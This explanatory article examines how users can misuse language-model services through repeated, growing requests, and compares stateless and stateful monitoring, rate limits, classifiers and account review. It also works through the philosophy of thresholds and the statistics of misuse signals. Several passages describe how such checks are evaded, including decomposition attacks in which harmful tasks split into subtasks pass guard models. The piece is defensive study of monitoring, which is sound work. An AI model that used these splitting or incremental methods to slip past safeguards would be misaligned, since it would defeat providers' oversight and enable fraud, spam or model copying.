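# Repeated and growing requests as a sign of misuse of language models, and where to set the limit

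## How a language-model service judges requests

Companies that offer large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish rules on what people may use them for and run checks to enforce the rules. Many of these checks cover one request at a time, where a request is a single message or call that asks the model for an output or an action. This works when one request reveals the misuse, such as a request for help writing malware. It works badly when the harm comes from the amount, because a user can keep asking for more of something the rules allow until the total does damage that no single request would have done.

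In a growing-quantity pattern, a user repeatedly requests the same kind of thing in rising amounts, and the rules allow each request on its own. This differs from decomposition, in which a user splits one harmful task into different parts that each look harmless. Much of the recent research on monitoring concerns decomposition, so its findings only partly apply to growing quantities.

Suppose someone opens an account, under which the provider records their requests, and asks for 20 personalised outreach messages. These are short emails, each addressed to a named person and tailored to what the sender knows about them. On the next five days, the same user asks for 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The provider in this example refuses any single request for more than 1,000 messages, and all six requests are well below that limit. But together they total 1,260 messages, more than half of them requested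 on the last day.

A small charity might leave this record if its first appeals brought in donations and it then worked through its list of past supporters. A fraudster might leave the same record after trying a story on 20 people and finding that it brought in money. The texts may also be similar, since both senders write warmly to strangers and ask them for money.

### What people obtain in quantity

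Outreach messages are model outputs, the most familiar resource a language-model service supplies. A shopkeeper who asks for a dozen product descriptions and later for a few hundred is using the same resource. Outputs are easy to produce, and their effect depends on what the user does with them, which the provider often cannot observe.

Users can obtain goods and services through agents. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an agent as a language model that works in repeated steps. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, whose reply it can read before the next step. If the tool is a ticket shop, the user can ask for two concert tickets, then four, then eight, all from a stock that other people also want. The shop may count how many tickets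 each buyer has taken, but the model's provider may see only the agent's calls.

Every request also uses computing capacity, whatever its subject. A student who runs the model over an entire archive overnight uses far more than one who wants a summary of a single article. Heavy use can affect other people even when the user has no bad intention. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a page for developers, explains that one person or organisation that sends too many requests could slow the service for everybody else.

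### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing to release the model GPT-6 Astra, lists the company's layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection after the event. Rate limits add another layer, though they are used to share out capacity as well as to prevent abuse.

The model itself can be trained to decline requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own adversarial cybersecurity set, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good results for requests that are objectionable in themselves. A request for 640 fundraising emails looks harmless on its own, so the model would need the earlier requests to judge it.

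A language model usually receives no record of requests from earlier sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation or agent run. Anthropic tells developers that its programming interface keeps no memory between calls by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each new request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless" unless the developer supplies earlier messages. Earlier turns in the same session do count, and Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that they can change what a model refuses. But if the account holder in the example opens a new session each morning, the model on the sixth day receives a request for 640 messages with no record of the 620 it has already written.

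In addition to the model's own judgement, a service uses classifiers, separate programs that check what the user sends or what the model writes for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm. When one detects a possible violation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write, so the amount of computation they need matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* favours probes, which need less computation because they work from the model's internal activations instead of the text. Those activations come from the same conversation, so a probe has no wider view of the user's activity than a classifier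 that reads the text.

Microsoft runs such a filter on the OpenAI models it hosts in its Azure cloud. The filter sorts text into four categories of harm, including hate, sexual content and violence. An appeal for donations fits none of these three. Microsoft does not store prompts or completions for filtering, so the filter has no record of a first appeal when it checks a second.

Rate limits, by contrast, restrict the volume of requests regardless of their content. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets maximum numbers of requests and tokens per minute for each customer organisation. The lowest of its three sets of standard limits allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute on the model Claude Opus 5.5. If the account holder sent a separate request for every message, the sixth day's 640 messages would use less than ten seconds' worth of the request allowance. At 200 tokens a message,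 they would use about a third of one minute's output tokens. New organisations may start on lower limits, which rise automatically as they build up a history of use, so steady growth leads to higher limits.

Two other rules on the same page are more relevant to repeated and growing requests. A ramp limit controls how fast an organisation's token use can grow by capping it at the highest recent per-minute use plus a step. A customer can climb by one step each minute, so one whose needs double overnight can reach the new level during the day. The monthly spending cap, $500 in the lowest standard tier, applies to a total, but that total includes everything the organisation buys, without separating bookkeeping from outreach messages.

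Account review is the last layer and uses the most context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then assess the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or ban the user, who may appeal. Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms abuse. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, it typically lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending them.

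Reviewers look only at accounts that have been flagged. When a business builds a product on a model, the provider may not be able to tell that business's users apart. Anthropic, for example, lets the business decide whether to pass on an identifier for each user. OpenAI can block a single identifier, and after repeated violations the whole organisation can lose access.

### Checks with and without a memory

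Stateless monitoring judges each request alone. Stateful monitoring keeps a record of earlier requests and judges new ones in its light. The gap between the two is a matter of arithmetic. Write q₁, q₂, … for the amounts in successive requests and L for the limit on any one of them. A stateless check verifies that each amount is no greater than L. After n requests, all that it guarantees about the total is

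q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ nL,

and the right-hand side grows for as long as the user keeps asking. With L at 1,000, six requests could yield 6,000 messages. A stricter limit does not cure this. At 100 messages per request, the account holder would still collect all 1,260 in thirteen requests.

A check that examines only the present request cannot detect repeated or growing requests, however sophisticated it is. If two people send the same request for 640 messages, it must treat them alike, even if one has never asked for anything before and the other already has 620. A check on a whole session can add up the requests in that session, but the total returns to zero when the user starts another. If a user makes one request a day for six days, each in a new session, every total covers only one request.

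Keeping a running total is simple. The provider stores one number for each account, the cumulative quantity over a stated period, and acts when that number reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 in the example, the provider does nothing for five days, and then the sixth request raises the total from 620 to 1,260. Choosing the threshold and deciding what should happen when someone crosses it are much harder than keeping the count.

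Most of the stateful systems that researchers and providers describe do not simply count requests. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) contrast a standard monitor, which scores the suspiciousness of one context at a time, with one that keeps evidence from earlier contexts, so that several moderate scores can together prompt a closer look. Microsoft scores customers on the frequency, severity and trend of harmful content in their prompts and completions. Both systems start from suspicious content, so if none of the 1,260 emails looks suspicious by itself, they have no evidence to accumulate, however long they keep records.

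OpenAI has built a narrower kind of memory into ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a conversation can look benign when the warning signs lie in an earlier one. OpenAI therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that it keeps for a limited time and uses only where a serious concern makes them relevant. In May 2026 the work covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore biology and cybersecurity. Those areas do not include bulk email. For Astra, OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitoring covers, but only for users it already considers high-risk.

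Anthropic comes closest to monitoring quantity itself. It summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account, to find conduct that looks "violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations. Separately, its investigators compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical patterns of use. A spike does not depend on what the requests are about, and a jump from 20 messages to 640 within a week could well register as one. Anthropic gives no figures for how large a spike must be or how often one leads to a genuine case.

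### False positives and missed cases

Any monitor will sometimes flag people who have done nothing wrong and sometimes let misuse through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts or conversations that it flags. Brown and colleagues measure it as the fraction of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something. At a false positive rate of 0.05 per session, their standard monitor identified essentially all the attacks that took place within a single context. But on a service with a million legitimate sessions a day, that rate would mean 50,000 interruptions a day.

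Pramod and colleagues fix the false positive rate, at under 10% in their tests, before measuring how much misuse a monitor catches, because misuse is rare in practice and a company can stop or examine only a small part of its innocent traffic. They also treat timing as part of success. A flag that comes after the harm is complete does not count as timely, however accurate it is. This matters a good deal for the outreach messages, because a reviewer who opens the file on the seventh day may reach the right verdict after about 1,260 emails have already gone out.

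Providers acknowledge both errors. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the company warns in *Path to Astra* that its extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

A provider can reduce both errors at once only if it has information that separates innocent users from guilty ones. A better reading of a request can sometimes supply that information. In the outreach example, a count alone does not, because the charity and the fraudster have the same six numbers. A rule based only on those numbers will stop both of them or neither, wherever the provider sets the threshold.

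## Requests that are permitted one by one and harmful in total

The charity and the fraudster each end up with 1,260 emails, but only the fraudster's emails do damage. A definition of a harmful total therefore has to refer to harm as well as to amount. Any rule for single requests accepts some risk. Write T for the most harm that the rule would accept from one request, h(r) for the harm that a request r does by itself, and H(r₁, …, rₙ) for the harm that n requests do together. The problem arises when

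h(rᵢ) ≤ T for every i, but H(r₁, …, rₙ) > T.

The user has collected piece by piece something the provider would have refused to supply all at once. The limit of 1,000 messages in the example is a rough substitute for T, because a provider can count messages far more easily than it can measure harm. Both senders pass 1,000 on the sixth day, but H is still close to zero for the charity, which writes to people who have supported it before.

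### How small amounts add up to harm

The harm of spam comes from its quantity. If each unwanted email takes its reader five seconds, one email is a trivial nuisance, but a million use up about 1,400 hours of other people's time. If every message does the same harm c, then Q messages do harm cQ.

Heavy use of computing capacity can do harm in a similar way. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers, includes "unbounded consumption" in its list for applications built on language models. The term means letting users run the model without adequate limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes a scenario called "Repeated Requests", in which an attacker sends so many requests that legitimate users can no longer reach the service. In another scenario, the attacker runs up costs that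 the service cannot sustain.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security company Invicti, the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP still advises limiting the number of requests from each source. But Invicti explains that counting requests is no longer enough, and that the entry also calls for spending caps and controls that account for tokens. The ranking is mostly based on professional opinion, because a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest.

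A provider that keeps a running total has to decide what to add up. In the outreach example, six requests produced 1,260 messages, so a provider that counted requests would record a total of six for the account holder rather than 1,260.

Sometimes harm begins only past a critical amount. If 300 fans want to attend a concert in a hall with 500 seats, a reseller's agent can buy and hold back 200 tickets without excluding anyone. Each further ticket excludes one fan, so the harm from Q tickets is zero up to 200 and Q − 200 after that. OWASP's 2025 entry contains a less exact case, in which someone trains a second model on enough of the first model's outputs to make a working copy. A dozen outputs would be useless for this and several hundred thousand might be plenty, but it would be hard to say in advance where between those figures the danger starts.

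Harm can also come from combining the answers to different requests, as in decomposition. A burglar might ask when a family goes on holiday and, separately, where the family lives. Neither answer is much use without the other, so h is small for each request and H is large for the pair. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that measures how language-model agents handle such tasks. Its 253 harmful tasks include tampering with audit records and financial crime. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

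The researchers then ran every subtask through three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, without including the overall task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.32% of the subtasks benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 labelled 97.00% and Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled 96.51%.

The researchers designed the subtasks to look benign and used the guards to confirm that they did, so 97% is not an estimate of how often a guard would pass the pieces of a real attack, which might be clumsier. But on a sample of 150 subtasks, the guards' labels agreed with human judgement in about 95% to 99% of cases, so the guards were mostly right about the pieces. A more accurate guard would give much the same labels, because the harm comes from combining the subtasks and the guard checks each one separately.

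One flagged piece might still reveal a harmful task. If each of six pieces independently has a 3% chance of being flagged, about 17% of tasks will contain at least one flagged piece. Six of the seven agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused at least 88% of the whole tasks but no more than 17% of the same tasks in pieces. Bulk outreach is even harder to detect this way. The 1,260 emails are variations on one text, so a guard that passes the first will probably pass nearly all the others.

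A series of answers can gradually reveal confidential information. Suppose a company's assistant may answer yes-or-no questions about pay but must not reveal anyone's salary. The company has 64 pay points, and an employee wants to know which one a colleague is on. Asking whether the colleague is in the upper half of the pay points leaves 32 possibilities, and asking the same about the remaining half leaves 16. Six answers are enough to identify the colleague's pay point.

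Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure this kind of leakage. They compare how strongly a person believes the correct answer before and after questioning the model. If the belief rises from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures the proportional gain in confidence. Multiplying it by p₁ gives more weight to leaks that leave the person nearly certain. Without that factor, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, even though the first rise leaves the person almost as ignorant as before.

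The salary example shows that damage can build up unevenly even when all six questions are of the same kind. With logarithms to base 2, the first answer produces a leakage of about 0.03, because the employee's belief in the right figure rises only from 1/64 to 1/32. The total leakage is 2.5 after five answers and 6 after the sixth, so the last answer does more than half of the damage.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if no single answer can leak more than ε on average, k answers can leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. The extra term can disappear when every answer follows from one fixed fact, as it does in the salary example. There, each halving of the possibilities leaks at most 1 by itself, and six halvings leak 6. This bound, like the bound nL on the number of messages, rises with every further request.

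To keep the total leakage over k answers within a budget B, a provider could let each answer leak at most B/k. With a thousand answers, each would have to reveal almost nothing about the forbidden subject. Glukhov and colleagues show that a strict limit also affects legitimate users, who get a useful answer only when the information they want overlaps little with the forbidden information. An employee asking about holiday allowances would lose little, but a union representative checking whether men and women receive equal pay could lose a lot.

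To use this mathematics, the provider must specify which answers are forbidden. The provider can do that for a salary, but the mathematics is of little help with fundraising emails, which contain no secret for a user to piece together.

### Decomposition, persuasion and retrying

Growing quantities and decomposition both consist of requests that are permitted individually, but they differ in how much the requests depend on each other. Every DecompBench task needs a sequence of dependent steps, so it fails if a user leaves one out. The account holder in the outreach example can skip a day and still use the emails from the other days.

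The two patterns also leave different records. Someone building up a quantity makes nearly the same request many times, while the parts of a decomposed task may have little in common. A monitor that works for one pattern can be useless for the other. For example, the detection system Magnet ignores duplicates in its record, so it cannot register quantity.

In gradual persuasion, a user leads the model from harmless material to content that it would have refused at the start of the conversation. The content becomes more severe, whether or not the amount increases. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, these attacks still depend on the model producing a forbidden output, which an output filter could block. At least one request at the end of such a conversation has h(r) > T, so even a check with no memory might catch it. In the outreach example, by contrast, the last email on the sixth day is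 no more objectionable than the first on the first day.

A user may also retry a refused request, perhaps in different words, hoping the model will eventually comply. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can receive different answers. The number of attempts grows, but the user obtains nothing until one succeeds. A provider can look for retries by counting refusals, but that count would be zero for both the charity and the fraudster, since the model answered all their requests.

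### The argument from one more message

If the rules allow every step towards a total, it may seem unfair to object to the total. The reasoning behind this complaint is easy to write out:

1. The rules permit one message.
2. If the rules permit n messages, they also permit n + 1.
3. Therefore, the rules permit any number of messages.

Applying premise 2 once leads to the conclusion that two messages are acceptable, and applying it 1,259 times leads to the same conclusion about 1,260. The argument is valid and premise 1 is hard to deny, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 2. In ordinary logic, this means accepting that, for some number n, n messages are acceptable and n + 1 are not.

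A sharp limit is easy to accept for concert tickets, where the 200th ticket excludes no fans and the 201st does. It is harder to accept for spam, because few people would believe that 620 unwanted emails are tolerable and 621 are an abuse.

Premise 2 is appealing partly because the word "permit" can apply to the next request or to the whole total. A stateless check permits one more message regardless of what came before. If that is what premise 2 means, it is true, but the conclusion is only that no single request ever breaks the single-request rule, which nobody had denied. To justify the total, premise 2 has to mean that one extra message never turns an acceptable total into an unacceptable one. This is a claim about harm, and the single-request rule does not support it.

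Philosophers call arguments of this form sorites paradoxes, after the Greek word for a heap. Ancient writers credited the heap puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain to something that is not a heap never seems to produce one, which implies that there are no heaps. Since heaps plainly exist, the premise about adding a grain must be wrong, even though nobody can name the grain at which it fails. Similarly, a provider's inability to tell a user exactly which message was one too many does not show that the total was acceptable.

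### Whether a single contribution makes a difference

Derek Parfit applied the puzzle to ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but after a thousand turns it is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

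Parfit argued that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also doubted that an effect nobody notices is no effect at all.

The growing-quantity pattern is closer to the old method, in which one torturer made all thousand turns himself. He could hardly defend himself by saying that each turn was imperceptible, and a fraudster who requested all 1,260 emails has no better defense. A large group of unconnected users who each request a few emails is harder to judge, because each user is responsible for only a small share. The provider supplies every message in both cases.

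Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may go up by one in return for $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each increase looks worthwhile because he gains the money and feels no worse than he did the moment before. If he keeps accepting, he ends up in such pain that he would gladly return the money to be back at 0.

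Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. One more step will still look worth taking when he gets there, and critics can fairly ask why he should refuse it just because he once made a plan. Quinn could answer that a man who reconsiders at every setting has nothing to keep him from going all the way to the top. A provider that judges each request separately is in much the same situation. It earns money from every batch of emails, each further batch adds little to whatever harm the earlier ones have done, and it cannot recall emails the user has already sent. It therefore has good reason to set a limit on the total before the requests arrive.

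Parfit and Quinn both build their cases around steps that seem to make no difference. Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), which he describes as a response to Parfit's chapter, that this appearance is misleading. He begins with "triggering cases", in which most contributions do nothing and an occasional one sets off a large effect. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, Et Cetera, calculates the expected effect of buying a chicken. Suppose a shop orders N more chickens each time it has sold N. A customer who has no idea how many the shop has sold has a 1/N chance of triggering an order for N chickens, so the expected effect of one purchase is 1/N × N, or one extra chicken ordered.

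Kagan thinks that the torture cases also contain triggers. If someone asked a victim at every setting how he felt, he would report no pain at the lowest and severe pain at the highest. His report must change somewhere in between, and at that setting one turn of the switch makes a difference he can notice. If Kagan is right, premise 2 fails at a definite step, even if nobody knows which, so every turn of the switch has some chance of being that step.

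Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that a change in what the victim reports does not establish a change in what he feels. When one feeling shades gradually into another, he has to switch descriptions at some point, and the settings on either side of that point may feel the same. In that case, Kagan's argument would show that the victim's reports change at some setting, but not that his pain does.

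Other philosophers have taken both sides. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), another post on Philosophy, Et Cetera, defends consequentialism, the theory that judges acts by their results, against Nefsky. It argues that cases in which no contribution supposedly makes any difference are always misdescribed. On its account, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

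The blog's description seems correct for the most familiar harms of bulk messaging. An unwanted email takes a few seconds of someone's time, which is a small but real harm, and each fraudulent appeal is another chance to deceive someone. Nefsky's objection is stronger for diffuse harms, such as the gradual loss of public trust in charity appeals. It would be hard to find any single email that lowered this trust, or a point at which people stopped trusting.

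The expected-value argument also depends on how much the person knows. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that it fails as a general answer to the problem. One of his reasons, described in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that supply chains contain buffers. Someone who learned the details of these buffers might be confident that their purchase was nowhere near a trigger, so the average effect of 1/N × N would not apply to them.

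Budolfson's point applies to monitoring. A provider with no record of earlier requests is like the ignorant customer, and has to assign the same average risk to an account's 40th message and its 940th. If the danger begins at around 1,000 messages, a provider that keeps a running total can treat the 40th as almost free of risk and look closely at the 940th. It can therefore be more lenient with small users as well as stricter with large ones.

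### What vagueness implies for a provider

Suppose, then, that premise 2 is not true for every number. Theories of vagueness differ about how it fails, and they suggest different ways to think about a provider's threshold.

One theory, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), is that the line is sharp but we cannot discover where it is. Some particular message turns an acceptable total into an unacceptable one. Williamson adds that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the line were at 900 messages, nobody could know that 899 was acceptable, because a belief formed in the same way about 901 would be false.

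If this is correct, a provider's threshold is an estimate that can be too high or too low. If the true line is 900 messages, a threshold of 1,000 allows 100 too many. The provider can be sure only about totals far from the line, and it has to decide whether it would rather allow too much or too little. It might accept some excess fundraising emails to avoid obstructing charities, but it would presumably be more cautious about information that could help someone hurt people.

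Other philosophers deny that there is a sharp line. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague word can acceptably be made precise in many ways, and that a statement using it is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose that reasonable people could draw the line for outreach messages anywhere between 500 and 2,000. A total of 100 is definitely acceptable and a total of 10,000 is definitely too many, but 1,260 is neither. Premise 2 is false because every way of drawing the line puts it at some number, although there is no particular number at which the premise definitely fails.

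In degree theories, statements about the middle range can be partly true. If "this total is acceptable" goes evenly from fully true at 500 messages to fully false at 2,000, it is about half true at 1,260. Each use of premise 2 reduces the degree of truth by only 1/1,500, which explains why every step looks harmless. The reductions become serious when someone combines hundreds of steps.

*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, applies the idea to the world itself, not only to words. The paper suggests it may be indeterminate whether a given total is harmful at all, and whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

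If any of these theories without a sharp line is right, more research would not reveal the correct threshold for outreach messages, because no single number within the range is correct. One provider could choose 800 and another 1,500 without either making a mistake. A response that becomes firmer as the total rises would also fit the facts better than a sudden switch from full service to none.

A provider may prefer to set the limit by convention. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, even though people mature gradually, because the law needs a date that everyone can check and 18 is within the range that most people find reasonable. Numerical limits on buying medicines work in a similar way. If a provider announces that an account may request 1,000 outreach messages a week before someone reviews it, that rule makes premise 2 false at 1,000.

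A conventional limit, such as 1,000 messages, helps users plan and saves staff from arguing over individual messages. But it treats a person who sends 1,001 messages differently from one who sends 1,000, although there is no moral difference between them. The provider can defend this by explaining why it needs a limit and why 1,000 is a reasonable one, without having to show that 1,000 is better than 999. A limit of three messages, or of 30 million, would be hard to defend because a convention can settle only the cases that were already doubtful.

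### Large totals that do no harm

The argument from one more message also works in reverse. Suppose that a million messages are too many. If n + 1 messages are too many, then n are too many as well, because one message fewer makes no noticeable difference. After 999,999 steps, it follows that a single email is too many. The reversed premise is as plausible as premise 2 and leads to an equally absurd result. So the lack of a clear stopping point does not justify a user's enormous total or a provider's very low threshold.

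A large total is not necessarily harmful, and assuming that it must be is a more common mistake. A hospital might use a model to write 50,000 appointment reminders a month. These are as repetitive as spam and may vastly outnumber the fraudster's emails, but the patients have appointments and want to be reminded of them. The harm per message, c, is zero or even negative, so the total harm from 50,000 messages is also zero or negative.

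Two buyers can take the same number of tickets with different effects. Suppose the reseller has already taken 200 of the 500 seats, and 60 of the 300 fans are pupils at one school. A teacher who buys 60 tickets for them pushes sales past the critical amount, but nobody loses a place, because the pupils would have needed 60 seats anyway. If the reseller bought those 60 seats instead and kept them off the market, the ticket shop would record the same 60 sales, but 60 fans would be unable to go.

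Similarly, a research group can use a large amount of computing capacity without harming anyone if it reserves the capacity, pays for it and leaves enough for everyone else. OWASP's 2025 definition refers to use that is "excessive and uncontrolled", and heavy use is not necessarily either.

Refusing requests that are harmless in total also has drawbacks that a count of messages does not measure. If the hospital reached a limit after 49,000 reminders, the remaining 1,000 patients would receive none, and some would miss their appointments. With a threshold of 1,000, the provider would refuse the charity's request for 640 emails on the sixth day, although it would have granted the same request on the first.

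## What repetition and growth say about a requester

A running total measures how much someone has taken from a service, which doesn't establish whether they are misusing it. The provider often has to judge that from the account's record, much as American drug wholesalers look for orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency. The record can raise or lower the probability of misuse, but it raises it less if innocent users often produce similar records.

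### Features that a provider can measure

Size is the amount in one request or the total over a period. In the outreach example, it is 640 messages on the last day and 1,260 over the six days. A toy shop advertising before Christmas might send as many messages as a fraudster. A large total can also come from several people using one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases the company investigated, describes a reseller that used one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

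Frequency is the number of requests in a given time. It would not flag the account holder in the example, who makes only one request a day. An agent working through a company's unpaid invoices may call the model every few seconds all night, and so may a program that collects answers to train a rival model. Regular intervals suggest that software is sending the requests, but much legitimate use also comes from software.

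A provider can measure the rate of growth by dividing each amount by the one before, which in the example always gives 2. A young business may double its use in a week. Engineers testing a new product may send ten requests, then a hundred, then a thousand, to find out how many it can handle before it slows down. A fraudster who has found a story that works may increase their requests in much the same way. The ratio means little when the amounts are small, since someone who goes from one message to eight has increased their use eightfold but still used almost nothing.

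A similarity score measures how closely requests resemble each other, for example by the share of phrases they have in common. Requests may score highly because a software test repeats one prompt hundreds of times to check that the answers stay consistent, because a business uses one template for all its customers, or because someone is producing variations on a scam.

Concentration is the share of an account's requests that use one capability, such as translation or writing code. Concentration may be close to 100% both for a translation agency and for a competitor who wants to copy the model's skill at translating.

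A provider can also compare an account with its own history. The account holder averaged 124 messages a day over the first five days, so the 640 on the sixth is about five times the average. But 640 also continues the doubling, so whether it counts as a departure depends on what the provider takes to be normal. An accountant's use may jump every tax season, while a similar jump in a dormant account may mean that someone has stolen the password. New accounts have no history to compare against. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use.

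Finally, a provider can compare an account with similar accounts. An unusual volume of requests may have an innocent explanation, as when a relief charity sends far more appeals than other charities in the week after an earthquake. It is harder to explain why an account on a personal subscription handles as much traffic as a large company. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring the ratio of subscriptions to usage and "enterprise-scale throughput". They report that some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. But a single heavy user could also have an unusual ratio.

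### How much a flag proves

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them are misusing the service, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose also that some signal, such as a total that has doubled five times in a row, appears in 80% of the misusing accounts and 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but most monitoring teams would be pleased with a signal this good.

The signal flags 80 of the 100 misusers and 1% of the 999,900 legitimate accounts, which is 9,999. Of the 10,079 flagged accounts, 80 (0.8%) are misusing the service.

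The signal is still informative. It is 80 times as common among misusers as among everyone else, and this number is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the signal if the account is misusing the service, divided by the probability of seeing it if the account is not. The ratio tells the provider how to revise the odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Before the signal, the odds of misuse were 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The signal multiplies those odds by 80, to about 1 to 125. It is strong evidence of misuse, but the starting odds were so low that misuse remains very unlikely.

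A second, independent signal that is 100 times as likely to appear in misusing accounts as in legitimate ones would raise the odds from 1:125 to 100:125, so about 44% of the accounts with both signals would be misusing the service. For example, the second signal might appear in 50% of misusing accounts and 0.5% of legitimate ones. The provider would then have a list of 40 misusers and 50 innocent customers, short enough for a person to read through. But the list would miss 60 of the 100 misusers, compared with 20 using the first signal alone.

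The absence of the first signal is also evidence. Only 20% of misusers lack it, compared with 99% of other accounts, so its absence cuts the odds of misuse to about a fifth.

All these results depend on the base rate, which the provider can only estimate because some misuse goes undetected. If 1,000 of the million accounts were misusing the service, the first signal would flag 800 of them and 9,990 others, so about 7% of its flags would be correct instead of under 1%.

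#### Signals that are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two signals are independent within each group. Among legitimate accounts, those with the first signal must be as likely as the rest to have the second, and the same must hold among misusing accounts. Many of the features above are not independent because they are calculated from the same few numbers. In the outreach example, six daily amounts determine the total, the growth and the departure from the average.

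Suppose that the first signal is steep growth and the second is a sharp departure from the account's own average. The second signal still appears in only 0.5% of legitimate accounts overall, but it appears in 40% of those that are growing steeply, because a busy season causes both. It appears in half of misusing accounts, whether or not they have the first signal. Of the 80 misusing and 9,999 legitimate accounts with the first signal, 40 and about 4,000 also have the second, so only 1% of the accounts with both signals are misusing the service. A provider that assumed the signals were independent among legitimate accounts would multiply the odds of misuse by 100 (50% divided by 0.5%) after seeing the second signal, and would estimate 44% instead.

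The correct multiplier is the ratio among accounts that already have the first signal, here 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. If the second signal appeared every time the first did, the multiplier would be 1 and the provider would learn nothing from the second signal. Five measures of the same surge can therefore look like overwhelming evidence while providing little more evidence than a single measure.

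A likelihood ratio also depends on which groups the provider compares. Six days of doubling may be rare among accounts in general, but if growing charities double their use as often as fraudsters do, the ratio between those two groups is 1. Steady growth could also be evidence of legitimate use. If it occurs in 4% of legitimate accounts and 2% of misusing ones, because misusers tend to start with heavy use, the ratio is one half.

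### The model-copying campaigns

The largest published cases of misuse through repetition involve copying models. In distillation, a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

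These are Anthropic's own claims. The company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and it used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It published totals and described its methods, but it did not publish the records an outsider would need to check its claims.

MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had over 150,000. In some of these, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores that a developer can use to train another model.

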